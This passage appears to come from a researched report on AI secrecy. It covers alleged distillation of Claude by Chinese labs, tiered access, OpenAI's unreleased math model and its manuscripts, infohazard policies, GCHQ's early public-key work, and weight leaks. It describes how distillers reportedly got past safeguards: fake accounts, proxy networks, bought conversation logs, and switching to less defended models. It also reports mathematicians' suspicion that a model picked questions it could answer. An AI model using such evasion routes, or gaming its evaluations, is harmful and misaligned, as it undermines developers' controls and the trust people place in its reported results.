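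The next accusations were larger. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers. The figures below are from unwire.hk and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

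| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | When, in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | March and April |
| SenseTime | No figure; allegedly bought records of conversations | |
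| MiniMax | No figure; allegedly ran a proxy network through a shell company | |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reportedly sent almost 3 million requests a day. Each contained a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 and presented Claude's replies as those of its own model, Kimi. Some of the forwarded material was sensitive, including, according to unwire.hk, working login details for a body linked to the Russian defence ministry. Customers of a hosted model generally can't tell which model is answering them or who else is reading their questions.

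Buying old conversations, as SenseTime is said to have done, is especially hard to stop. The original users may have been legitimate customers, so the host sees nothing unusual. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as the main gap in the companies' defences.

Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to the June accusation when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times asked for comment. They quote Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic named three months later. The Chinese foreign ministry has called similar charges by the American government groundless.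 None of this directly addresses the fake accounts or the traffic that Anthropic says it traced. But Anthropic is the only source for most of the numbers, and outsiders can't check its logs.

Critics also accuse the American companies of double standards. Lichtenberg (2026) compared the February charges with Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

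### How much of rivals' progress distillation explains

Anthropic says the rapid advances of these Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, calling distillation the core of six companies' development strategy and listing versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models those companies used.

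Neither claim is backed by a measurement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results, but only the accused companies could do this. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion. It uses the claim to defend American limits on chip exports to China, which hold back its competitors.

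Some of the agencies' dates are also hard to reconcile. They say that DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of its models, but not for the original R1. The error, if it is one, doesn't rule out that DeepSeek distilled GPT-4o, which is also on the list and was available before R1's release.

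If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges each produced 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, less than 3% of the 5.5 trillion in Olmo 3's first training stage. A student model needs that first stage, or something like it, before it can learn much from a teacher model's answers. So Alibaba would still have had to build a capable base model with its own data and chips.

Three per cent could still matter a great deal if it went into the last stages of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, the abilities Anthropic says the companies targeted. Good worked examples are expensive to produce by other means, but a teacher model can produce them in bulk.

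The raw counts may also include exchanges that served other purposes. Infobae reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to research model architectures. This probably helped Alibaba too, but only as a good assistant helps any programmer. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) mentions experts who think distillation alone can't explain how fast Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are improving. Based on the public evidence, distillation most likely saved these companies time and money in the later stages of training, but nobody outside them can say how much.

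### Access by degrees

A developer that hosts a model can give customers different levels of access. Shevlane proposed that developers set each person's level according to how likely they are to misuse the model and what they need it for. Google was already doing something like this with its image-recognition service, which could identify the faces of certain celebrities, but only for customers Google had approved.

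In 2026 developers applied the idea to hacking. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had used to look for flaws in closed-source software. In September, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra widely but made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests, and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

Both companies were responding to the difficulty of filtering requests to find software flaws, which look much the same whether they come from the software's owner or a thief. Vetting the people who make the requests can help tell them apart. Selected defenders also get time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The disadvantage is that defenders who aren't selected, such as a volunteer who maintains a widely used open-source library, go without the tool and may face attackers using other tools in the meantime.

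Some evidence suggests that stronger safeguards divert attackers. According to Infobae, Zhipu first targeted the cyber abilities of Fable, a more advanced Claude model, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. That is a success for Fable's safeguards, but it also means that developers have to protect older models that can still do harm.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of the misuse cases it describes, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The report covers a selection of the cases Anthropic detected, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The American agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, a company can train a rival model on the answers that even a well-defended model gives to permitted questions.

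### The price of leaving control with the developer

Customers of a hosted model depend on the host's prices, rules and continued existence, and they have to accept its surveillance. Xataka reports that Anthropic blocked 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, which required close monitoring of how people used Claude. In March the company secretly began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones and proxy servers, and it dropped the checks after a researcher discovered them.

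Outside researchers can test only the model's answers, and an experiment may give different results after the host updates the model. They may also need the host's cooperation. Carlini's team attacked only OpenAI's production models because only OpenAI gave permission in advance, and the team withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. This caution was reasonable, but it let the company decide what the public could learn about its product.

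Defences against distillation could mislead auditors. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. An auditor testing a model for racial bias might, like a distiller, send thousands of nearly identical prompts, changing only a name each time. If the host mistook the auditor for a distiller, the auditor could publish findings about altered answers that ordinary customers never see.

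Shevlane thinks a developer that hosts its model can still give researchers much of what they would get from open weights. A researcher could upload a program that examines the model's internal calculations, and the developer could run it and return the results without releasing the model. Approved researchers could have deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. These arrangements depend on the developer's willingness to admit critics, so Shevlane suggests that governments could require a minimum level of access.

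He also disputes the idea that publishing a model distributes power over it. Anyone who downloads the weights can use them, but has no say in how others do. The benefits may also be uneven, since an employer can use AI to monitor its staff, who can hardly do the same in return. A host, however, has power over how others use the model, and can refuse to serve a government that wants to track dissidents.

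That is a good argument for having someone in control, but it doesn't show that this should be a company that makes money from each query. Governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and Shevlane argues that they could set similar rules for who may use which AI capabilities. He also suggests a shared hosting service, where independent experts would decide on access to many developers' models. This would help small laboratories that can't afford to host a model themselves, but it would also put many valuable sets of weights in one place.

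## Publishing results without the software

A developer can publish a paper, a benchmark score or some of a model's output without giving customers access to the model. Outsiders then cannot query the model or inspect its files, but they do learn that the developer succeeded. People who argue about secrecy in AI often claim that this fact is most of what there was to keep secret.

### How a result helps a rival

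The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that no fact a government could release about atomic weapons mattered more than their existence. He thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

Part of the effect is financial. Suppose a laboratory is considering a $20 million project that would be worth $100 million if it worked. The laboratory puts the chance of success at 10%, so the expected return is $10 million and it declines. Then a rival announces that it has done the same thing. The laboratory raises its estimate to 60%, and even if coming second halves the project's value, the expected return is now $30 million. The project is now worth funding, even though the laboratory has learned nothing more about how to do the work.

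A result can also narrow the search for a working method. If a laboratory has five candidate methods, only one of which works, and each takes three months to test, it will need nine months on average to find the right one. A sentence in a rival's paper that rules out three of them cuts the average to four and a half months. Many papers go further and describe the method, which gives the reader much more than proof that the goal is reachable.

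The argument is weaker when the hard part is doing the work. For example, only a handful of companies can make the most advanced computer chips, even though everyone knows it is possible.

### Four systems that others matched

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the two middle versions in May and August. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees, published their own model of the same size as the largest version. They estimated that training would cost about $50,000 at ordinary cloud prices, but they used free cloud credits.

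OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated that version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, which was already public, so by then withholding the largest version protected very little. The delay did give researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text.

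A more recent case is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described in *Nature* in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. The paper outlined the algorithm in detail but included no code, and outsiders could use the system only through a website that limited the number of predictions and the molecules they could try. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that they could not check the claims. DeepMind released the code in November and made the weights available to approved academics. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released comparable systems by September.

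OpenAI disclosed less about o1, its first reasoning model, which it previewed in September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and published two charts showing that accuracy rose with more training and with more reasoning time. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with open weights and a paper on its method. It reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1.

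| System | Disclosed | Withheld | When others matched it | What confounds the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 (history) | Paper, sample texts, smallest version | Larger versions at first; training code and data | August 2019, after six months | Smaller versions were public; another group had published suitable training code |
| GPT-3, 2020 (history) | Paper with architecture, settings and data sources; hosted access | Weights, training code, filtered data | May 2021 by Naver, which kept its model private; July 2022 for a model anyone could download | Few groups had enough chips, and most of those that did kept their weights |
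| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Paper with an outline of the algorithm; limited website | Code and weights for six months | August and September 2024, after three to four months | AlphaFold 2 was already open, and the main training data were public |
| o1, 2024 | Scores, two charts, a few worked examples; hosted access | Weights, training recipe, most of the reasoning | January 2025, after four months | DeepSeek had published related work in February 2024; OpenAI alleges distillation |

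If knowing that a result is possible were most of what rivals needed to match it, all four delays should have been short. Three were, but in each of these cases the rivals had more than that knowledge. Gokaslan and Cohen had a paper to follow, and the teams that imitated AlphaFold 3 had its predecessor's code.

The o1 case comes closest to a fair test, because OpenAI's announcement indicated a general direction but didn't explain the method. Outsiders guessed at several techniques, including searching through a tree of possible next steps and training a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported trying both and finding that neither worked well enough. It succeeded with a simpler method that mostly rewarded correct final answers. The announcement may have persuaded DeepSeek to keep going, but DeepSeek still had to find a method that worked.

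These cases are also famous, partly because someone matched their results. A result that nobody managed to reproduce, or that was wrong, rarely appears in such a table.

GPT-3 fits the argument worst. OpenAI published more about how it made GPT-3 than about how it made o1, yet the public waited more than two years for a GPT-3 equivalent.

### Why open equivalents of GPT-3 took so long

Ben Cottier studied this delay in 2022 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He compiled a database of nine language models, most of them similar to GPT-3 in size and ability. For each one he recorded what the developer had published and why, using papers, training logs and conversations with researchers. He estimated how much sooner other groups would have finished if they had received the unpublished material. The estimates are his judgements, with 90% ranges.

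Nearly all the developers had published their architecture and their training settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. Five of the nine had withheld their training code, and only one had released its whole dataset. Cottier argues that developers published their methods because details make a result believable and because good researchers prefer to work where they can publish.

The published settings saved imitators some money. Cottier estimated that Meta spent about $6 million on computing to train OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, and that knowing OpenAI's settings saves 8% of such a cost, or about $440,000. These figures are rough, and his range for the saving runs from 1% to 20%. Cottier first guessed that finding good settings takes 35% of the computing, while a researcher at an AI company told him about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own,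 for a weighted average of about 16%, then halved that because imitators could have borrowed settings from other published models.

He closely examined two imitators of GPT-3. EleutherAI, whose members were mostly part-time volunteers, set out to reproduce the model and in February 2022 released GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B to approved researchers that May.

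| What OpenAI might have published | Time saved for EleutherAI | Time saved for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Two months (range one to six) | Two weeks (range one to six) |
| Dataset and the code to process it | Four weeks (range one to ten) | No separate estimate |

Missing code delayed EleutherAI more because it had fewer experienced engineers. But the delays for code and data add up to only about three of the 21 months between GPT-3's paper and GPT-NeoX-20B, even if they didn't overlap. A lack of computing power accounts for much of the rest. EleutherAI said it copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to test alternatives, even for a model with 20 billion weights, and it never trained a model of GPT-3's size.

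Meta had the chips, and its training log for OPT-175B covers only about 11 weeks. This suggests that the two-year delay was due less to the difficulty of the work than to the wait for a company with enough chips to decide to share the result. Most of the companies that could match GPT-3 sooner had reasons not to share, either because they wanted to sell access or because they worried about misuse. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had not released its model LaMDA. Meta published its model partly in reaction to restricted access, which it complained kept researchers from studying how such models work.

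BLOOM, which an international group of researchers released in July 2022, was the first model of this size that anyone could download. Cottier thought OPT-175B and BLOOM together would advance the performance of language models on practical tasks by about half a month, because more people could try out prompts and fine-tune the models. He expected almost no effect on the development of better models. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI already had their own code and had moved past GPT-3, so they had little to learn from an equivalent of that two-year-old model.

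That finding concerns only weights that came out late, and Cottier could not observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020. It also comes from a period when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones from scratch. Many groups now start from someone else's open weights and add reinforcement learning, so a new release may help them build a better model as well as a better application.

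Cottier also predicted, with 70% confidence, that the three leading developers would publish less each year. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 supported his prediction: it gave scores but not the model's size, architecture, data or training method. Readers had to trust the scores or test the hosted model themselves. An outsider can check a mathematical proof, by contrast, without knowing anything about the system that wrote it.

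### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026 a rumour tested the existence argument in an unusual way. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down under these equations and reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI says an unreleased model showed that this can happen.

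CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's ‘Millennium Problems’* reports that OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September, after hearing what it called a rumour that another Millennium problem had been solved. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* says the rumour was that two had been solved. OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents on the problem and had a proof 88 hours later. It then contacted the researchers behind the rumour, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, to propose a joint announcement. Their result turned out to concern the forced Euler equations, a related but different problem, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

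So an inaccurate report prompted an expensive project, which succeeded. This supports Wiener's point about attitude, though the rumour wasn't the only cause. OpenAI had begun training a new model in late August and had found it much better at mathematics than its predecessors, so the company might have tried the problem soon anyway. Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians already expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

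OpenAI may have received data from Buckmaster and Alpöge as well as a rumour. They had used several AI models in their work, including OpenAI's Codex. In the statement CNN quotes, Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was accusing nobody. OpenAI denies seeing their work before they released it, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

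### 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model

OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August. It said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) noted at the time that it gave no count of its failures. In September the company claimed to have resolved more than 100 open problems but did not name them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in a public repository, grouped into 372 families of related results.

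OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the source of the manuscripts only as an "internal frontier model" that the company is working to release responsibly. OpenAI gave this model about 4,000 problems in an evaluation, which produced the manuscripts. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 63% of the 372 families as claimed full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

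About 42% of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof includes the theorem in exact notation and every step of the argument, and a small program checks that each step follows from the ones before. The program can also list any assumptions the proof relies on. If it accepts the proof, readers don't have to trust the reasoning of the person or machine that wrote it.

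One 199-page manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had never been able to rule out zeros in even a narrow strip of constant width beside the line where the real part is 1. The manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem takes only nine lines to state in Lean and uses the zeta function from Lean's standard library of mathematics, which makes it hard to hide a trick in the statement. A mathematician can read the nine lines and run the checker without reading the 199 pages. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the check.

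A reader still has to check that the formal theorem is the one the paper claims to prove, and mismatches can be hard to spot. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who overlooks this can state a theorem that looks like a famous problem but is much easier to prove. According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

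The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the written and formal versions can also differ. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to understand the verified proof may therefore be studying a different, unverified one.

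### Errors in the unverified manuscripts

More than half of the results had no formal proof, and the first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. The company also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

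Errors can spread because the manuscripts cite one another. One contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This extends a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, the proof has a gap even if all its own steps are right.

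Checking the rest by hand will be slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

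Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have started by releasing the manuscripts it had verified in Lean. That would have spared mathematicians some wasted reading, but it would also have delayed many results that are probably right and that others can now help check.

### What the manuscripts leave out

OpenAI has not disclosed the model's name, size or training method. It published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the result families, and Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only those ten. This may be why International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* repeats a report that OpenAI had not published the prompts.

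Readers can't tell how good the model is from the number of successes either. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems. OpenAI also hasn't listed the problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland wants such a list because it would show which kinds of mathematics the model is bad at. Several mathematicians also doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. If it did, it could have favoured questions it could answer. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

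Rivals did learn that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at between $100 and $1,000. A company that had assumed such work needed 10,000 agents, as the Navier–Stokes result did, now has a reason to try it on a smaller budget. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names the zeta result as one exception to the standard procedure, and adds that people edited that paper to make it readable.

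The published prompts look simple. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes one line that told the model to resolve a problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". OpenAI was in effect giving the model Wiener's advantage by telling it to expect an answer. Nobody outside the company can say whether the line made any difference, because that would require running the same model with a different prompt and comparing the results.

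A competitor might also use the manuscripts directly, by testing its own model on the same problems or training it on the verified proofs. If it then caught up, it would be hard to prove that the manuscripts were the reason. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) says that Anthropic and Google had reported advances in AI mathematics before the release. One user quoted by thezvi says his agents had already solved some of the same problems using publicly available models. If that is right, other people already had part of the ability when OpenAI published.

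OpenAI disclosed even less about its next big result. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is logically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five outside physicists assessed it. On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied, having checked that the formal theorem matched the problem, and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which remained unpublished. Anyone with a computer can now check that the theorem holds. Physicists who want to understand why it holds can study the code and Tadeusz Balaban's papers from the 1980s, whose techniques the proof extends.

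## Publishing nothing

Even a bare result shows rivals that a goal is reachable, so a developer who wants to reveal nothing has to keep its results private too. Some researchers would go further and withhold ideas that nobody has yet built into a system.

### Whether to publish ideas

Some users of LessWrong, where the 2012 exchange took place, think AI safety researchers should stop publishing nearly all their technical work. They distinguish capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, from alignment research, which is meant to make powerful systems pursue the goals people intend. Most insights into how AI works can help with both, but capabilities research has far more people and money, so it is likely to gain more from anything published.

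On this view, alignment research needs to finish before capabilities research does. Suppose dangerous systems are eight years away and reliable alignment methods are ten. Publishing an idea that saves capabilities researchers two years and alignment researchers one would reduce those figures to six and nine. Alignment methods would arrive sooner, but three years after dangerous systems instead of two.

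Critics on the same forum calculate differently. They assume that ten people work on capabilities for every equally skilled person who works on alignment. If every alignment researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would go only about 10% faster, and their published alignment papers should accidentally speed it up by even less. If secrecy made alignment research half as fast, that loss would be much greater than the benefit of withholding this accidental help.

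That reply is about averages, and a single idea can matter far more than the average. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with safety helped to develop it, and it turned erratic text predictors into products such as ChatGPT. People dispute whether it sped up the field much, since companies that wanted a useful product had strong reasons to look for something similar.

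Critics also point out that AI companies already have more ideas than they can test and lack evidence about which ones work. They therefore gain little from a speculative essay and a lot from a tested method for training networks faster. This is a good argument for deciding case by case whether to publish, which is roughly what two safety organisations chose to do.

The first was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to make a powerful AI safe, and it could not predict what its answers would lead to. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more reliable but no faster, or probability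 theory, which was developed for other purposes but helped researchers invent the networks that recognise pictures of cats.

MIRI also gave a psychological reason. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The institute admitted that the policy had a real drawback, because it would make it harder to work with outsiders on the same problems. In December 2020 it said that the research it had started under this policy had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed, because they have not seen most of the work.

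The second organisation was Conjecture, a London company. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into three levels: secret projects, which only named people may know about; private ones, which particular groups may discuss; and public ones. Each secret or private project has a written list of who knows about it. The policy covers faster training code and also the company's interest in a training method somebody else has already published, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the method.

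Conjecture limits who within the company knows its secrets because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each has a 95% chance, and to 4% if each has a 90% chance. If 1,000 people know, the chance is close to zero even at 99% each (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). Real lapses aren't independent, and many never reach anyone who could use them, but the calculation supports the 2012 commenter's suspicion that a secret was unlikely to survive if too many people were involved.

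### GCHQ's secret

For more than two decades, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept secret a major idea, that people could send each other coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Until the 1970s, they had to agree on one. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that supplying keys to the armed forces was a headache, but that everyone thought it was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone, which described a scheme where the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the callers share no secret.

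In January 1970 Ellis proved that coded text could in principle work similarly. His proof used tables of numbers far too large for anyone to build. GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a practical version without success until 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a new recruit, found one overnight. He said in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that it had helped not to know how many people had already tried.

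In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and tells everyone their product, *N*. To send a number *M*, the sender raises it to the power *N*, divides by *N* and transmits the remainder. For example, if the primes are 5 and 7, *N* is 35. To send the number 3, the sender divides 3³⁵ by 35 and transmits the remainder, 12.

To decode it, the recipient needs a number whose product with *P* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *Q* − 1. Here that number is also 5, because 5 × 5 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. The recipient works out 12⁵ = 248,832 and divides it by 7, which leaves a remainder of 3, the original message. An eavesdropper who knows 35 and 12 has to split 35 into its prime factors first. That is easy with 35, but no ordinary computer can do it in a reasonable time when the primes have hundreds of digits.

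Academics who knew nothing of this work made the same discoveries within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a way for two strangers to agree on a key. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman then published the method now called RSA, which includes Cocks's version as a special case.

| Discovery | Internal GCHQ paper | Public paper | GCHQ's lead on paper |
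|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages without a shared secret are possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | Six years |
| A practical method using prime factors (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | Three years and four months |
| A simple way for strangers to agree on a key | August 1976 | November 1976 | Three months |

The last lead was longer in practice because Malcolm Williamson of GCHQ thought of the method well before he wrote it up. Ellis acknowledges that GCHQ had not already thought of another early public design, which Hellman published with Ralph Merkle, though that design proved weak.

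GCHQ made little use of its lead. Cocks says that the agency seriously considered building his system and rightly decided that it was too demanding for the computers of the time. In his 1999 article *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, the journalist Duncan Campbell puts more blame on isolation. Williamson wrote in one of his papers that he had come to doubt the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. An academic with the same problem could have asked mathematicians anywhere in the world.

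Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics but never saw why it mattered. Soldiers already trust the people above them in the chain of command, so an army has little need to write securely to strangers. He is right that the British missed digital signatures, which let a reader confirm who sent a message. He also says they did not think of using the method to manage keys, but by Ellis's account, he started from that problem.

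According to Chalkdust, GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with its intelligence allies. Otherwise, secrecy seems to have kept it from other governments and from companies for a few years. That may have helped an agency that reads other people's messages, though none of these accounts shows that it did. GCHQ lost the credit, the patents and the help that Williamson wanted. Campbell thinks secrecy also made the world less safe, because engineers later used the published methods to verify arms treaties and control nuclear weapons. If Cocks is right about the computers, earlier publication might have brought those uses forward by less than the dates suggest.

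The secret had lost most of its value by 1977, but GCHQ kept it for another 20 years. Gutmann (1997), in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973*, quotes an official note explaining that GCHQ had decided "on balance" to keep Ellis's 1987 history internal. GCHQ published the history in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died. It released retyped copies of the early papers rather than the originals, so historians could not check the dates themselves, although Diffie and other experts accept GCHQ's claim.

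GCHQ kept its secret about as well as a secret can be kept. Rumours reached Diffie in the early 1980s, but none of these accounts suggests that the method leaked beyond GCHQ and its allies before academics published it. GCHQ lost its exclusive hold on the method because other people were working on the same problem. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since Cocks needed one evening and no equipment, while many ideas in machine learning are of little use until someone has tested them on thousands of chips, so a rival without the chips may take longer to catch up.

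### How unpublished work gets out

AI companies have been less fortunate than GCHQ in keeping secrets, because employees take some with them when they leave. An engineer who moves to a competitor can't legally take files, but can hardly forget that a certain method failed. California, where several of the largest developers are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a rival.

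*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why ideas are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few files and restrict access to them, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. The report lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain these ideas.

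In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had read staff conversations on an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, without reaching the systems where it builds its models. The same year, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computers while secretly working with Chinese firms. Ding already had permission to see the files. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

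A developer can also lose control of a model by giving copies to people it trusts. Meta announced its LLaMA language models in February 2023 and offered the weights to academics, officials and other researchers, considering each application separately. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, someone on the message board 4chan soon posted a link that let anyone download them through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file to one another. Meta's takedown requests could remove individual postings but not the model, because there was no central copy to delete.

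Two American senators wrote to Meta that June on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, given how few protections it had used. They also asked whether it had considered alternatives, such as offering the model through an API or in a restricted, Meta-hosted environment. Either would have kept the file in one place, but researchers would have depended on Meta for every experiment. Meta's spokesperson defended the policy as a balance between responsibility and openness. In July the company published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

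Conjecture's calculation applies here too. Suppose Meta had approved 500 people and each had a 1% chance of sharing the file. The chance that none of them did would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Vetting can lower each person's chance of sharing the file, but it has to be extremely good to offset the number of people.

### How well developers protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing staff, exploiting software flaws and breaking into a building. It also defines five levels of security against theft, based on the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

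| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
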